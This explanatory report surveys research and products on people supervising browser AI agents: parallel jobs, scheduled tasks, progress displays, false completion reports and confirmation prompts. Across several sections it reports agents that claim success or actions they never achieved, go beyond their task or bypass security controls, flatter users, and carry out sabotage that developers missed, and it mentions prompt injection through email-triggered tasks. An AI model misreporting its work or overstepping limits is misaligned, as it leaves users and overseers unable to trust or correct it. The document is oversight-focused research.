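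Faster agents don't necessarily let a person supervise more jobs. In *Fan-out*, a 2004 paper by Olsen and Wood, people raced to find targets in a maze using simulated robots. When robots of one type became five times faster, the average number that a person kept active fell from 4.44 to 1.62, because the robots reached the next obstacle sooner. People kept more robots active when the robots were smarter. In a maze with fewer obstacles, they kept 1.84 of the simplest robots active and 9.09 of those that could plan a route around what they saw. A browser agent that clicks faster but asks as many questions per job would likewise need attention more often.

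When several agents have questions waiting, the user has to decide which to answer first. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models agents that share one person, who checks in intermittently and answers one question at a time. An agent can continue with other parts of its job while it waits, so the most urgent job doesn't always need the first answer. Suppose one agent is making an urgent hotel booking but can spend three more minutes comparing hotels before it needs an answer, while another is filling in a less urgent expense form and can't continue without one. The user can answer the question about the form first without delaying the booking.

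Wang and colleagues proved that no ranking based on each job alone is always best, because the right order depends on all the jobs. In 864 simulated cases, their method, which estimates how much the jobs in each pair delay each other, reduced costs by 18% to 31% on average compared with three standard rules for when to ask. It also did better in a smaller test with real AI agents. The model assumes that the person's answers are always correct, which is least likely when many questions are waiting.

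### Where the comparison with robots fails

Crandall and colleagues' calculation applies to robots that don't affect one another's performance. Two tasks that share a cart or calendar do affect each other, and the user needs extra time to sort out the conflict.

A more serious difference is that a browser agent's errors may not show. Olsen and Wood's robots stopped when they could make no more progress, so it was obvious when they needed help. An agent that misreads a fare may carry on for ten minutes and present a plausible but wrong result. Counting those ten minutes as neglect time makes the fan-out look high, because the agent never asked for help.

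People often miss such errors even with a single agent. Long and colleagues cite a study of more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to detect sabotage inserted by a coding agent. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested how well people could check the answers of an agent that operates a computer. A new display helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but it didn't meaningfully improve their accuracy. The participants worked for a large technology firm and had used agents before, so the general public would probably not do better.

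People can spend time with an agent without checking its work. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants described continuing to interact with an AI without thinking about the content of the exchange. One became more careful only after the AI cited an article that didn't exist.

Web tasks also differ in their stakes, but the fan-out formula weights a minute spent on a newsletter subscription the same as a minute spent on a non-refundable flight. A user could reasonably run ten jobs that only look things up and compare prices, and still want to watch a single expensive booking from start to finish.

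Overload is also harder to recognise in a browser. An operator with too many robots can see some standing still, but a browser user with too many jobs can keep them all moving by approving every request without reading it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this condition oversight saturation and warns that it can begin well before anything visibly fails.

### People supervising several AI agents

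The closest studies of people supervising several AI agents are of programmers, whose tools made this common before browsers did. Long and colleagues interviewed 14 experienced developers at their own research organisation. Eight usually ran three sessions at once, and most ran between two and four. Each developer's maximum was between three and eight, except for one who could hand 20 small, isolated problems to agents in the cloud.

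All 14 users described extra work coordinating and monitoring the agents. They forgot what they had asked for in another window, or discovered that an agent had been waiting for an answer. Many had started parallel sessions to fill time they would otherwise have spent waiting. One user who ran five or six at a time was "pretty much always answering questions from the machine" and compared it to coding full time again.

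The researchers then tested ParallelPilot, which adds a dashboard and session logs to its planning tool, with 16 developers from the same company. Each had 20 minutes to complete six small programming tasks with ParallelPilot, and another 20 minutes for six similar tasks with an ordinary coding assistant. Half used ParallelPilot first. The table gives the averages, with survey answers on a scale from 1 to 7.

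| Measure | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Tasks completed, out of six | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Noticing when an agent finished or needed help | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Feeling in control | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Success in redirecting an agent | 3.94 | 4.13 |

The first three differences were statistically significant, and the last two were not. Developers ran about one more agent and were much better at noticing when an agent needed them, but they didn't feel significantly more able to correct it. One participant preferred to work without the tool, partly out of fear of giving up control.

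Even three agents may be too many for a browser user who wants to check the results. The study lasted only minutes, the researchers were testing their own tool, and participants did not have to review the code or merge the agents' changes. It therefore measured how many agents people could keep busy, but left out much of the time needed to check the agents' work.

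## Tasks that start on a schedule

A scheduled task can start while its owner is asleep, and by its tenth week the owner may have forgotten about it, whereas someone who has just started four agents knows they are running. The agent follows instructions written weeks ago for pages that may have changed since, and there may be nobody around to answer a question.

### What the user saves

In most products, a scheduled task is little more than a saved prompt and a timetable. Anthropic explains that in Claude Cowork, Claude saves the user's prompt as the task's instructions and runs them at the chosen interval, each time in a new session. Wording that made sense in the original conversation may then be unclear. For example, "Order the same again" is clear just after the user and the agent have filled a cart together, but five weeks later the agent has to work out what "the same" means, probably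 from the shop's order history.

A ChatGPT monitoring task, which watches for a change such as a parcel's delivery, can use information from its earlier runs, according to OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*. A task created inside a project, a folder of related chats and files, can't open the files stored there. Users can share a task through a link, which includes the title, instructions, schedule, original time zone and sometimes the chosen model. The link leaves out chat history, saved memories, attached files and the logins of connected apps, so a colleague's copy won't include, for example, the owner's remembered preference for aisle seats.

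In Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, the user can save a prompt that has already worked as a shortcut, then click a clock icon to run it daily, weekly, monthly or annually (Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome*). ChatGPT agent, which browses on OpenAI's servers, lets the user set a task to repeat once it has finished (OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*). Both designs sensibly encourage people to try a task before leaving it to run unattended, although a trial under normal conditions shows little about how the task will handle a problem such as an out-of-stock item.

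### What starts a run

A clock usually starts these tasks. On ChatGPT, free users can schedule a task at most once a day, and only for a broad window such as the morning, while eligible paid plans allow hourly runs and exact times. OpenAI also caps the number of active tasks at 3 on the Free and Go plans, 5 on Plus, 10 on Business and Edu, and 15 on Pro and Enterprise. An hourly task runs 168 times a week, and each run can use up part of the plan's allowance even when there is nothing to report, such as when a tracked parcel hasn't moved.

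Other tasks start when an event occurs. ChatGPT can respond to a new Gmail message, a Slack post or activity on GitHub, where programmers share code. It can do so up to 30 times an hour and 720 times a day across all of a user's tasks. Copilot Cowork can respond to Outlook email, Teams chats and meetings, and the user can narrow the trigger to one sender, an @mention or a keyword, according to Microsoft's release log for the product, *(Co)work in Progress* (ilyagrebnov, 2026).

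Unlike a schedule, an event trigger lets outsiders influence when a task runs. If a task responds to every new email, anyone who knows the address can start it at any time and have the agent read what they wrote, which makes prompt injection easier. Limiting the trigger to one sender helps, unless someone takes over that sender's account.

A few tasks don't come from the user. When someone connects a financial account to ChatGPT, OpenAI may add a weekly finances update to their list, and it runs until they pause or delete it.

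### What a run can reach

A scheduler and a browser are separate pieces of software and often run on different computers, so many scheduled agents can't fill a shopping cart. Perplexity's first scheduled searches, for example, could look up the price of coffee every Thursday but couldn't add coffee to a cart.

Perplexity's newer agent, Computer, can run recurring jobs in the cloud using the user's credits. Karo, the reviewer who has used Computer almost daily, reported in Product with Attitude that two automations took far more credits than expected. Karo had to buy more on top of a total of 45,000, worth $450 at about a cent each. That total matches what Product with Attitude lists for a new Max subscriber, 10,000 credits a month plus a one-time bonus of 35,000. This is one heavy user's experience, but any misjudged cost adds up when a job repeats. A job that turns out to use 300 credits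 costs $3 once and $156 over a year of weekly runs.

Claude in Chrome comes closest to offering scheduled browser tasks in the full sense. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome release notes* list recurring browser tasks among the features added on 24 November 2025, when the company opened the extension to all Max plan subscribers. Claude works in the user's own Chrome, with the user's logins. The extension uses Chrome's "alarms" permission to start tasks at set times, and Claude can work in the background only while Chrome is open. The computer presumably has to be awake, with Chrome running, when a task is due to start.

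Claude Cowork's scheduled tasks, by contrast, run on Anthropic's servers, so they start on time even if the user's computer is asleep, and they can search Slack, do web research and use other connected services. However, Cowork can use a browser only while the desktop app is open, so with the laptop shut, a Thursday grocery task would start on time but couldn't access the supermarket account.

ChatGPT can similarly run a task in the cloud if it needs only connected services, but a task that needs files on the user's computer requires the computer to be on and the desktop app to be running, according to OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks*. A repeating ChatGPT agent task has a remote browser, but each run uses one of the user's monthly agent messages, so a daily task uses about 30 a month.

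### Microsoft's recurring tasks run in Copilot

Microsoft offers recurring tasks in Copilot Cowork, not in the Edge browser. By August 2026 Cowork could run tasks on a schedule and could work in the user's Edge, but it couldn't use Edge for a scheduled task. Nopanen (2026), in *Copilot Cowork browser use*, tested the browser feature that month and found that it works only during an active browser session. Cowork opens a hidden tab in Edge on the user's computer and uses the sign-ins already there, so an unattended task has no browser to work in.

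When this happens, Cowork can still do part of the request. In Nopanen's expense report example, it can pull the receipts from Outlook and draft the line items, then tell the user which step needs Edge. This is one user's account of one company's set-up, but it fits Microsoft's reminder that the computer has to stay awake until a browser task finishes.

On 30 October, Microsoft (2026) announced Automations, a section of the Copilot app that runs Cowork tasks on a schedule or when a chosen event occurs. It went first to Frontier, the company's early-access programme, and was due worldwide in November. Nopanen's test predates this release, so the restriction on browsing may no longer apply. Even so, an employee who wants a recurring web task sets it up in Copilot, and at most part of the work takes place in Edge.

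In the same announcement, Microsoft introduced Autopilot, an always-on agent that works towards goals without a schedule, much like Perplexity's Teammates. Microsoft planned to start releasing it to Frontier users in November. Autopilot has its own account, mailbox, files and remote computer, whereas Cowork's event-triggered tasks run as the user, with access to whatever the user can see. A separate account should make it easier to limit what the agent can access and to tell afterwards whether the agent or the person did something.

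| Product | Date | What starts a run | Runs with the computer off | Browser in a scheduled run | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity's first scheduled tasks | At launch | Clock | Yes | No | TestingCatalog |
| Claude in Chrome | November 2025 | Clock | Presumably not | User's Chrome | Anthropic |
| Claude Cowork | 2026 | Clock | Yes | Only with the desktop app open | Anthropic |
| Copilot Cowork | August 2026 | Clock or event | Yes, for steps outside the browser | No | Nopanen |
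| ChatGPT scheduled tasks | Late 2026 | Clock or event | Yes, unless it needs local files | Remote browser, through ChatGPT agent | OpenAI |

### Recording a routine instead of describing it

Microsoft's Skills Recorder, announced at Ignite, lets users demonstrate a routine instead of writing it down. It saves the demonstration as a skill, a reusable set of instructions for Cowork. On 19 November 2026 the preview had not yet been released, and 凤凰网 reported that the recorder would require the same licence and carry the same usage charges as Cowork in Edge.

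Microsoft also has an older tool with almost the same name, Skill Recorder. It records work on the screen and produces skills for the Microsoft products Cowork, Scout and Copilot Studio (Smith, *Tools Streamline Creation of Reusable Skills, Scheduled Automations for AI Agents*, August 2026).

Anthropic's Claude in Chrome extension includes a recorder. The user presses record, goes through the steps, stops and saves the result as a shortcut, which can run on a schedule. Recording works only in the extension's "classic" side panel, not in the newer one that Anthropic now gives to most subscribers.

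A single demonstration leaves many instructions unstated. Suppose an employee records the monthly download of a supplier's invoice and clicks "October" while recording. The software has to infer whether to download October's invoice or the latest one each time. If it wrongly settles on October, the December run downloads the October invoice again and finishes without an error. The recording also doesn't show what to do if the supplier hasn't issued the invoice yet. Someone writing out the instructions might have thought of both problems.

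Skills Recorder could also run into the limit Nopanen found. If scheduled Cowork tasks still can't use Edge when the recorder arrives, an employee could teach Cowork a web routine in a few minutes but would have to be at the computer every time it ran.

### Missed runs and retries

When a run doesn't happen on time, software can skip it, run it late or try again. *Scheduled tasks*, from the data company Snowflake, describes the rule for its coding agent, Cortex Code. If the app is closed or the computer is asleep when a task is due, the agent skips the run. When the user reopens the app, the agent makes up the most recent missed run and discards the older ones.

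How well this rule works depends on the task. If a laptop stays shut for three Thursdays, a weekly grocery task would run once when the owner returns, which is what most households would want. A task that files each week's expenses would miss two weeks of them unless its prompt asked for everything since the last filing.

ChatGPT pauses a task that needs something from the user, and may pause one that has been inactive. It also pauses a task if the user archives or deletes its chat, so someone clearing out old conversations can accidentally stop a weekly task. Users can see each task's latest result and past runs on the Scheduled page. CustomGPT.ai, which sells custom chatbots, warns on its help page *How scheduled tasks works* that it neither retries a run that fails partway nor sends an alert, and advises users to check the conversation history.

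Not retrying a task is sometimes better. Programmers call an action idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Looking up a price and setting the quantity of milk to two are idempotent, but pressing "add to cart" and placing an order are not. A task can safely start again from the beginning only if every step it already completed was idempotent, or if the agent first checks what the earlier attempt did.

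### Permission given in advance

An agent that reaches a confirmation step while the user is asleep can wait, give up or rely on a standing permission. Waiting is the cautious choice, but if the user approves Thursday's order on Saturday, the delivery slot may be gone and the prices may have changed. If the user still hasn't answered by the following Thursday, the next run may prepare a second order while the first is pending.

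A standing permission avoids the delay, but someone who approved a $24 order in March has not seen the August order that relies on that approval.

For event-triggered tasks, Microsoft's Cowork by default drafts a reply for the user to approve and send, but users can decide how much freedom each trigger gets. On ChatGPT, an action that sends a message or changes data in another service may need approval, in which case the task pauses until the user reviews it. Company administrators can control whether members may grant lasting permissions. Claude in Chrome's newer panel starts in "Automatically approve" mode, in which Claude checks each action for safety and pauses only when it judges that the user should decide. If a scheduled run uses that mode, the user relies on the model to recognise which actions need their review.

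Companies still limit what unattended tasks can do. Scheduled tasks in Claude Cowork can't use financial accounts that the user has linked to Claude. Scheduled ChatGPT tasks can summarise recent spending, but activity in linked financial accounts can't trigger a task. Copilot in Edge for Business asks the user for passwords, payment methods and approval of sensitive actions, according to Microsoft's *The enterprise browser for secure AI at work*. Claude in Chrome can request a login from the password manager 1Password, but the user has to approve each request with a fingerprint or another biometric check, and can't do so in advance. A scheduled shopping task will therefore often stop at a login page or before payment.

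### A weekly grocery order

Suppose a household has found an agent that can complete the purchase. Every Thursday at eight, the agent buys milk for $4, bread for $5 and coffee for $15, with standing permission to spend up to $40 per run. The first few orders arrive as planned.

In the fifth week the supermarket's login expires. The agent opens the site, finds a sign-in page and stops. This is the mildest of the failures because the agent takes no wrong action, but unlike a one-off error, it will recur on every run until someone signs in.

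In the ninth week the supermarket redesigns its product pages, and the main button for coffee now starts a monthly subscription. A macro would probably have stopped, but the agent finds a button that seems right, and the household gets a subscription on top of its weekly order. The run looks successful because coffee still arrives.

By the fourteenth week, the price of coffee has risen to $26. The total is now $35, still under the limit, so the agent buys the coffee. A person shopping in a store might have picked another brand. Prices can rise for months without exceeding a household's generous limit, but a separate limit for each item would have caught this increase.

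A bad connection can cause a duplicate order. An agent might place an order at 8:04 and lose the network before the confirmation page loads. The software records a failure and tries again at 8:10. The cart is empty because the first order went through, so the agent refills it and pays again. Each $35 order is within the per-run limit, but the household has spent $70. The household could instruct the agent to check for an order from the same day before buying anything. A weekly spending limit would be better than one per run, and a prepaid card topped up with $40 a week would enforce it even if the agent misread its instructions.

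A scheduled task can fail even when the agent makes no error. If a family goes away for two weeks and forgets about its scheduled milk order, the agent orders the milk as asked, and it spoils on the doorstep.

Rare errors also become likely over many runs. If each run has a 98% chance of going well, independently of the others, the chance that all 52 runs in a year go well is 0.98 to the power of 52, or about 35%. On average, the household would have about one bad run a year. That estimate is too low for faults that persist, like the expired login. If someone checks the results only after every fourth run, a persistent fault that begins in a random week spoils an average of two and a half runs before anyone sees it. Checking the shop's order history every Friday would limit the damage to one run and, at a minute per check, take 52 minutes a year.

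## How the browser reports progress and results

Most users depend on the browser's own reports to follow an agent's work, although a household can bypass them by checking the shop's order history every Friday. The browser reports through the live page, a list of steps, a mark on the agent's tab, a dashboard, a notification, a final summary and the browsing history. These channels vary in how much detail they give, and an error that is obvious in one can be invisible in another.

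Suppose a user asks an agent to book a restaurant table for four on Friday at seven. The agent might choose Saturday. The site might display a confirmation without saving the booking. The agent might get stuck reloading the same page. Or it might book the right table and also sign the user up for marketing emails.

| Channel | Wrong day | Booking not saved | Agent stuck | Unwanted sign-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
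| Live page | Visible as it happens | Hidden | Visible | Visible as it happens |
| List of steps | Visible if the step records the date | Hidden | Visible as repeated steps | Visible if listed |
| Mark on the tab | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |
| Dashboard | Hidden | Hidden | Suggested by a long running time | Hidden |
| Completion notification | Hidden | Hidden | Suggested if it never arrives | Hidden |
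| Final summary | Visible if the agent gives the date it really chose | Hidden | Hidden until the task ends | Visible if mentioned |
| Browsing history | Hidden | Hidden | Suggested by repeated visits | Usually hidden |

None of the channels reveals the unsaved booking, because they all depend on what the site sent to the agent's browser.

### Watching the page

According to Google, a Chrome user can click "Switch tabs" beside a task in the Gemini chat to see the page where auto browse is working. A user watching the restaurant's calendar could notice the agent clicking Saturday and intervene before it submitted the form. A user who returned a minute later would see only the page the agent had reached by then. Even a user who watches constantly can miss things, because an agent such as Neon Do can act on text that the user would have to scroll down to see.

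Watching also uses up the time the user hoped to save. Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, interviewed 12 people who use AI agents every day about waits of about 15 seconds to several minutes. Ten often watched the agent to catch mistakes. One had stopped an agent that was looking in the wrong folder, but most found agents' running commentary hard to follow. Eleven sometimes switched to other work, and seven turned to their phones or social media, where they could spend longer than they intended. One person often missed when an agent finished, even when watching for it.

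The researchers then built Sidecar, a chat panel beside the agent's own chat that is unrelated to the sidecar in Comet. A second AI model reads the agent's work as it happens and points out choices that the user's request left open, such as the formula an agent used to calculate how many dishes a potluck needs. The user can ask Sidecar questions, but Sidecar can't change the agent's work.

Sixteen people each did one task with Sidecar and one without it, either building small web tools or generating videos. They spent 13% of their waiting time in other tabs with Sidecar and 35% without it. Six participants discovered an unwanted decision while the agent was still working. Participants also felt less distracted with Sidecar, but their median rating of mental demand rose from 2.5 to 5 on a seven-point scale.

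That is a poor trade-off for someone who wants to answer email during a hotel search, because Sidecar makes the wait more useful by keeping the user on the task. It might be worthwhile for an expensive booking. The test covered one session per person and no browser errands, and five participants said novelty contributed to their interest.

### Reading the list of steps

A list of steps lets a user catch up after looking away. According to the AI Agent Index, Comet shows a record of its reasoning and actions, and LatestLY's *Perplexity Comet Update* reported that Perplexity had changed the assistant to show exactly what it was doing. Microsoft Research's experimental agent, described in *Magentic-UI* (2025), links steps in its list to screenshots of the browser.

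Microsoft's researchers used this agent for the three experiments in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, each with 12 participants. In the first experiment, participants ran three tasks at once: adding a pizza to a cart, collecting tuna recipes, and working out whether a family would save money with annual aquarium passes. Even with a person supervising, one of nine pizza attempts, five of ten recipe attempts and ten of twelve aquarium attempts produced a wrong result.

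The failed pizza order shows how a step list can mislead. The participant had added garlic puffs and fries, and believed the log's list of three items in the cart, but the browser showed only two. In the aquarium task, the agent estimated the child's price in six attempts because it couldn't find the real one. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer.

The second experiment tested three ways of shortening the record: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a written summary with links to screenshots, and a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. When the agent's answer was wrong, people recognised this 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the summary and 65% with the checklist. Each design came with different questions, so the percentages are only a rough comparison. But they fit the reasons people gave for accepting wrong answers, which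 were often that the agent's steps seemed reasonable. An agent can follow reasonable steps to book a restaurant and still book the wrong day.

In the third experiment, the researchers added the checklist to the full log. As mentioned earlier, this display made people faster and more confident but hardly more accurate (77% compared with 73%). Confidence rose most when people accepted a wrong answer, averaging 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 without it.

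The checklist itself may have encouraged this false confidence, because a clearer display makes an unreliable record easier to believe. The researchers filled in the checklist from the agent's own account, as a real product might, so a requirement the agent wrongly recorded as complete received a green tick.

### Icons, dashboards and notifications

Someone working in another tab sees much less of the agent's progress. Chrome keeps an icon on auto browse's tab while the task is running, whether the agent is filling in the form or repeatedly clicking a button that doesn't work.

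A dashboard, such as the "mission control" for Comet's background assistant, gathers several jobs in one place. Chrome lists Gemini Spark's browsing jobs under Recent Tasks. These lists are most useful for parallel tasks, because the user can see which jobs are still running without visiting each tab. But a booking made for the wrong day also appears as finished.

Only notifications can reach a user who has stopped looking, and most of the delay in the drone experiment came from operators who hadn't noticed a problem. ChatGPT can announce the results of scheduled tasks by push notification, email or both. OpenAI says push notifications need the user's permission, and that to get them on a phone, the user has to create a task in the mobile app. Someone who once dismissed the permission request may never receive a notification. Email is safer for a weekly task, though users can easily stop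 reading a regular message.

Completion alerts also fail when an agent gets stuck in a loop, because they depend on the agent deciding that it has finished. A time limit would solve this. If a restaurant booking usually takes five minutes, the browser could alert the user after fifteen, whatever the agent is doing.

### Which failures users notice

*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence on what goes wrong when people delegate work to AI agents. The researchers collected 163,487 posts about agents from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026. The study covers agents that behaved in ways the user hadn't expected or wanted, so it excludes cases where an agent wasn't capable of the task.

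The researchers read posts to draw up a first list of failures, then had an AI model look for kinds they had missed and classify the whole collection. The model found 6,623 examples in 4,367 posts. The researchers sorted the examples into 23 kinds of failure in seven groups.

| Group | Kinds | Share of examples | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Termination and resources | 3 | 29.0% | Running without progress, wasting money or time, stopping too early |
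| Adherence | 4 | 26.8% | Ignoring instructions, departing from an agreed plan |
| Misrepresentation | 4 | 17.3% | Reporting actions the agent never took, citing sources wrongly |
| Autonomy boundaries | 6 | 15.7% | Going beyond the task, taking serious steps without asking |
| Social norms | 4 | 6.8% | Overconfidence, flattery, giving in to the user against the evidence |
| Exposure of information | 1 | 2.5% | Revealing data to people or tools that shouldn't have it |
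| Deceptive optimisation | 1 | 1.9% | Meeting a target without achieving its purpose |

The most common kind was running without progress, with 1,017 examples, or 15.4% of the total. One user of Cursor, a coding tool, described an agent that had tried to stop itself 294 times. In 679 examples, or 10.3%, agents misreported their own actions. One agent reported updating 15 files, but the user later found that it had missed one.

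Over the 18 months, the share of adherence failures fell from 31% to 21%, while the share of termination and resource failures rose. The researchers suggest that as agents got better at following instructions, people gave them longer jobs, which left more room for waste.

These percentages describe what people post about on Reddit. In July and August 2026, Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 experienced users about five kinds of failure, with 14 to 17 people judging each kind. Participants read short scenarios, said whether they had experienced something similar, and rated how serious the failure was and how easy it would be to notice. How often they had experienced a failure bore almost no relation to how often it appeared on Reddit. Eleven of 17 had seen an agent run without progress, while only one of 14 had had an agent expose information.

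Participants expected the kinds of failure they rated as more severe to be harder to notice. The rank correlation between severity and ease of noticing was −0.61, where −1 would mean that the rankings were exact opposites. Participants gave the highest severity ratings to agents that bypassed security controls, at 4.2 out of 5, and agents that exposed information, at 4.1. Taking serious steps without asking and misreporting actions were also among the severe failures that people thought they might miss. Flattery, by contrast, is visible to the user.

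Participants estimated how noticeable a failure would be, so the study doesn't show how often people miss one. People who had experienced a kind of failure rated it easier to notice and less serious than other participants did. Familiarity may explain this, but there is also a selection effect, because people can't report failures they didn't notice. The same effect applies to the Reddit posts. Memory is unreliable too. When asked for an example before seeing any scenarios, only 36 of the 73 participants described a specific failure of this sort.

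The evidence also leans heavily towards programming. Almost half the posts that described a failure came from a community for users of Anthropic's Claude, and two other communities were devoted to the coding tools Cursor and GitHub Copilot. Of the survey participants, 45% were software engineers. Programmers have an advantage over people who use browser agents, because their tools can list every line an agent has changed. One participant had learned to read that list every time instead of trusting the agent's summary. A person who has asked an agent to update a dozen website accounts has no such list, so misreported actions may be harder to catch on the web than in code.

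### When the agent reports success by mistake

The user's main record of a finished job is often the agent's final summary. Google warns that this summary may report success by mistake. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens when a website does not work as expected.

The researchers ran seven websites of their own and gave agents 519 tasks, such as marking emails as read or returning a purchase. The agents did each task twice, once on the normal site and once after the researchers had introduced a problem. Some pages loaded slowly, some contained misleading records, and some displayed a "Saved" message when the site hadn't saved anything. A competent person could work around every problem. To score a run, the researchers ignored the agent's report and checked the site's stored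 data.

The six main agents used models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The problems lowered their success rates by 22.9 percentage points on average, and the best agent's rate fell from 72.1% to 44.5%. In 75% of the failures the researchers classified, the agent declared the task finished although a required change was missing. Depending on the agent, 54% to 85% of the runs it declared finished had failed.

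In one run, an agent built on Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a return and received a false success message. It ended the task at the fifth step without opening the order to see whether the order's status had changed. Agents failed 70% of the runs with this type of problem. In a smaller set of 140 tasks, people passed 85% of those that mainly tested whether someone checks the result. The six agents passed between 20% and 41% of such tasks in the full set.

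Yin and colleagues designed the problems to be difficult, so their figures overstate how often a summary is wrong on a site that works properly. Newer models may also check their work more often. But *WebPageBench* (2026), which verified results on a different set of 152 tasks, found that an agent using Gemini 3.8 Flash signalled completion on 99.3% of them and succeeded on 71.1%.

The agent reports completion in 99.3% of runs, so the report hardly separates successful runs from failed ones. Before a task starts, the user can expect a 71.1% chance of success. After a completion report, that chance rises only to 71.6% (71.1 / 99.3).

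Agents that work only from screenshots also make the opposite error by completing a task without reporting success. In the same tests, Fara-1.5-9B solved 63.8% of tasks, but it both solved the task and reported success in only 49.3% of cases. A user who thinks a restaurant booking failed may start the task again and book a second table.

Screenshot agents are also more likely to get stuck. Yin and colleagues tested three, and two failed mainly by repeating the same action without progress. They identified this by looking for at least five identical actions in a row, and a browser could use the same rule to warn a user about a stuck job.

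*Research finds AI agents haven't quite mastered real-world browsing tasks* (Hale, 2026), a news story from the same month, covers a ranking of 45 AI agents by the company Decodo. The full headline adds that the agents fall short "despite claiming they can". *AI agents fail to ace browsing tasks in Decodo test* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Decodo compared the makers' documentation with practical tests, so the claims are the makers' advertising. The ranking doesn't measure how often an agent reports that it has finished a task when it hasn't.

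### Better evidence than a summary

An agent's summary is weak evidence that a task succeeded, because the model that did the work also writes the summary and relies on the same pages. If it clicked Saturday on a booking calendar after misreading it as Friday, it will probably write Friday in the summary. If the site displayed a false confirmation, the model will repeat it.

Researchers have had the same difficulty scoring agents. *CAP* (2026) notes that evaluators who see only the final output can't reliably verify a long task, so they count some failures as successes. *Mage-VL-Cowork* (2026) retested five models on an offline version of WebVoyager, a common test of browser agents, and checked the sites' databases. The models scored between 12.8 and 33.1 points lower than in published results from live websites. One cause was runs that seemed successful but had left an empty cart or an unsubmitted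 booking, though the offline test may also differ in other ways.

A receipt is better evidence because it comes from the business. A confirmation email from the restaurant shows the day and time in the restaurant's own records, so it would reveal the Saturday mistake. If the email never arrived, the user would have a reason to check. But many web tasks, such as adding items to a cart or changing a setting, don't produce a receipt. A receipt also covers only its own transaction, so the restaurant's email wouldn't mention the marketing list.

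To find unwanted changes, the user needs a record of the account before and after the task. Yin and colleagues scored their tests this way. For a task to mark five invoice emails as read, they checked that those five emails, and no others, had changed. In 18% of the classified failures, the six main agents had made every required change but also altered something they shouldn't have. A summary that listed only the requested work would not have shown the error. A browser could save copies of a cart, calendar or settings page before and after each job and highlight the differences, as programming tools do with code.

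The third kind of evidence is the site's current state. After the restaurant's site displays a confirmation, the agent or the user can open the list of upcoming reservations and check whether the booking is there. This works even if the confirmation page was wrong, as long as the list is freshly loaded from the site's server. Yin and colleagues suggest that agents reread the relevant information this way before they finish.

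Such a check could make a user much more certain of the result. Suppose the agent is the one that succeeded 71.1% of the time, and the reservation list shows every successful booking but, because of some other error, also seems to show 5% of the failed ones. A user who finds the booking there can be about 98% sure that the task succeeded, compared with 71.6% after reading the agent's report.

An agent that checks its own work by rereading the page may misread it again, so its message that it has checked is not independent evidence. Mittal and colleagues recommend that products give users screenshots or short video replays. A picture of the cart would have shown that an item was missing from the pizza order. But a screenshot of a false confirmation page is no better than a summary, so the browser should reopen the reservation list before taking the screenshot.

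In the browsing history, Chrome marks the sites that Gemini visited. The agent doesn't write this history, so users can use it to catch some false reports, though it doesn't show what the agent clicked or typed. If the summary describes prices from three airlines and the history shows visits to only two, the third price needs checking.

For the weekly grocery order, the browser could end each run by opening the supermarket's order history in a new tab, taking a screenshot and attaching it to the notification. The household could then spot a $26 coffee, a duplicate order or a missing one without visiting the site every Friday.

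## When the agent stops to ask the user

An agent that stops before paying gives the household a chance to refuse a $26 coffee, while a screenshot of the order history shows it to them only after they have paid. The pause helps only if someone is there and reads the question before answering, and both are less likely when the task runs in the background.

### Plans, questions, confirmations, sign-ins and takeovers

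When a user asks auto browse in Chrome to book a hotel in Denver for a weekend, Gemini shows a plan, and the agent starts once the user approves it. Google advises users to check that Gemini has correctly interpreted their request and their personal information. Gemini chooses which sites to use and may share personal details with them, so the plan is the user's first chance to object.

While working, the agent may find two rooms at the same price and ask which one the user prefers. Before it submits the guest details, it asks for confirmation. If the site requires a password, the agent asks for permission to sign in with Google Password Manager. At the payment page, it asks the user to take over.

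Approving the plan can catch a misunderstanding before the agent has done anything, but not a mistake on a page the agent hasn't opened yet. A confirmation covers a single action, just before the agent takes it. The agent asks a clarifying question when it lacks information, so the user has nothing to approve. A takeover gives the strongest protection because the user has to perform the action.

Google publishes lists of these steps. Chrome may ask the user to take over to finalise a financial transaction, accept terms of service or create an account. It aims to ask for confirmation before it:

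- starts a task
- sends a communication
- modifies the user's data
- submits a web form
- schedules an event
- opens a site with highly sensitive financial or health data

An agent that "may" or "aims to" ask the user is not guaranteed to do so. Google warns that Gemini could complete a purchase without permission, or ask the user to take over a step it could have done itself.

OpenAI has different rules for when the user must take over. When it introduced Operator, its early browser agent, it said the agent asked the user to take over to type in a password or payment details but needed only approval to submit an order. ChatGPT's cloud browser also asks for confirmation before it makes a payment or confirms a booking. A user who is away from the computer can answer in the chat. Auto browse isn't available in Chrome on an iPhone or iPad, so a Chrome user who has to finish a payment generally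 needs to go back to the computer.

### How long a permission lasts

Chrome is meant to ask again each time it reaches an action on its list. Perplexity chose a broader rule when it updated Comet in November 2025. Comet asks before it clicks links, fills in forms or extracts data from a page, and TechRadar reported that the user's choice then lasts for the rest of the task. Holguin, in *Perplexity Comet Assistant adds advanced multitasking and user permission controls*, presented this as a way to reduce interruptions.

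The user gives this permission knowing only what they asked for, and it covers pages the agent hasn't reached. If one of those pages contains a prompt injection, the agent already has permission to click when it reads it. Brave's *Agentic Browser Security*, which examined prompt injection in Comet, recommends that the user confirm every sensitive action, whatever they approved earlier. For example, the agent should always ask for confirmation right before sending an email.

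Perplexity moved closer to that position. According to ICAI's *Perplexity Introduces Enhanced Controls and Safeguards for Comet Assistant*, Comet users can browse by hand, let the assistant browse once, or let it act automatically. In every mode, the assistant pauses before logins and purchases. Evoke Security (2025) also listed sending email and changing the calendar among the actions that need confirmation.

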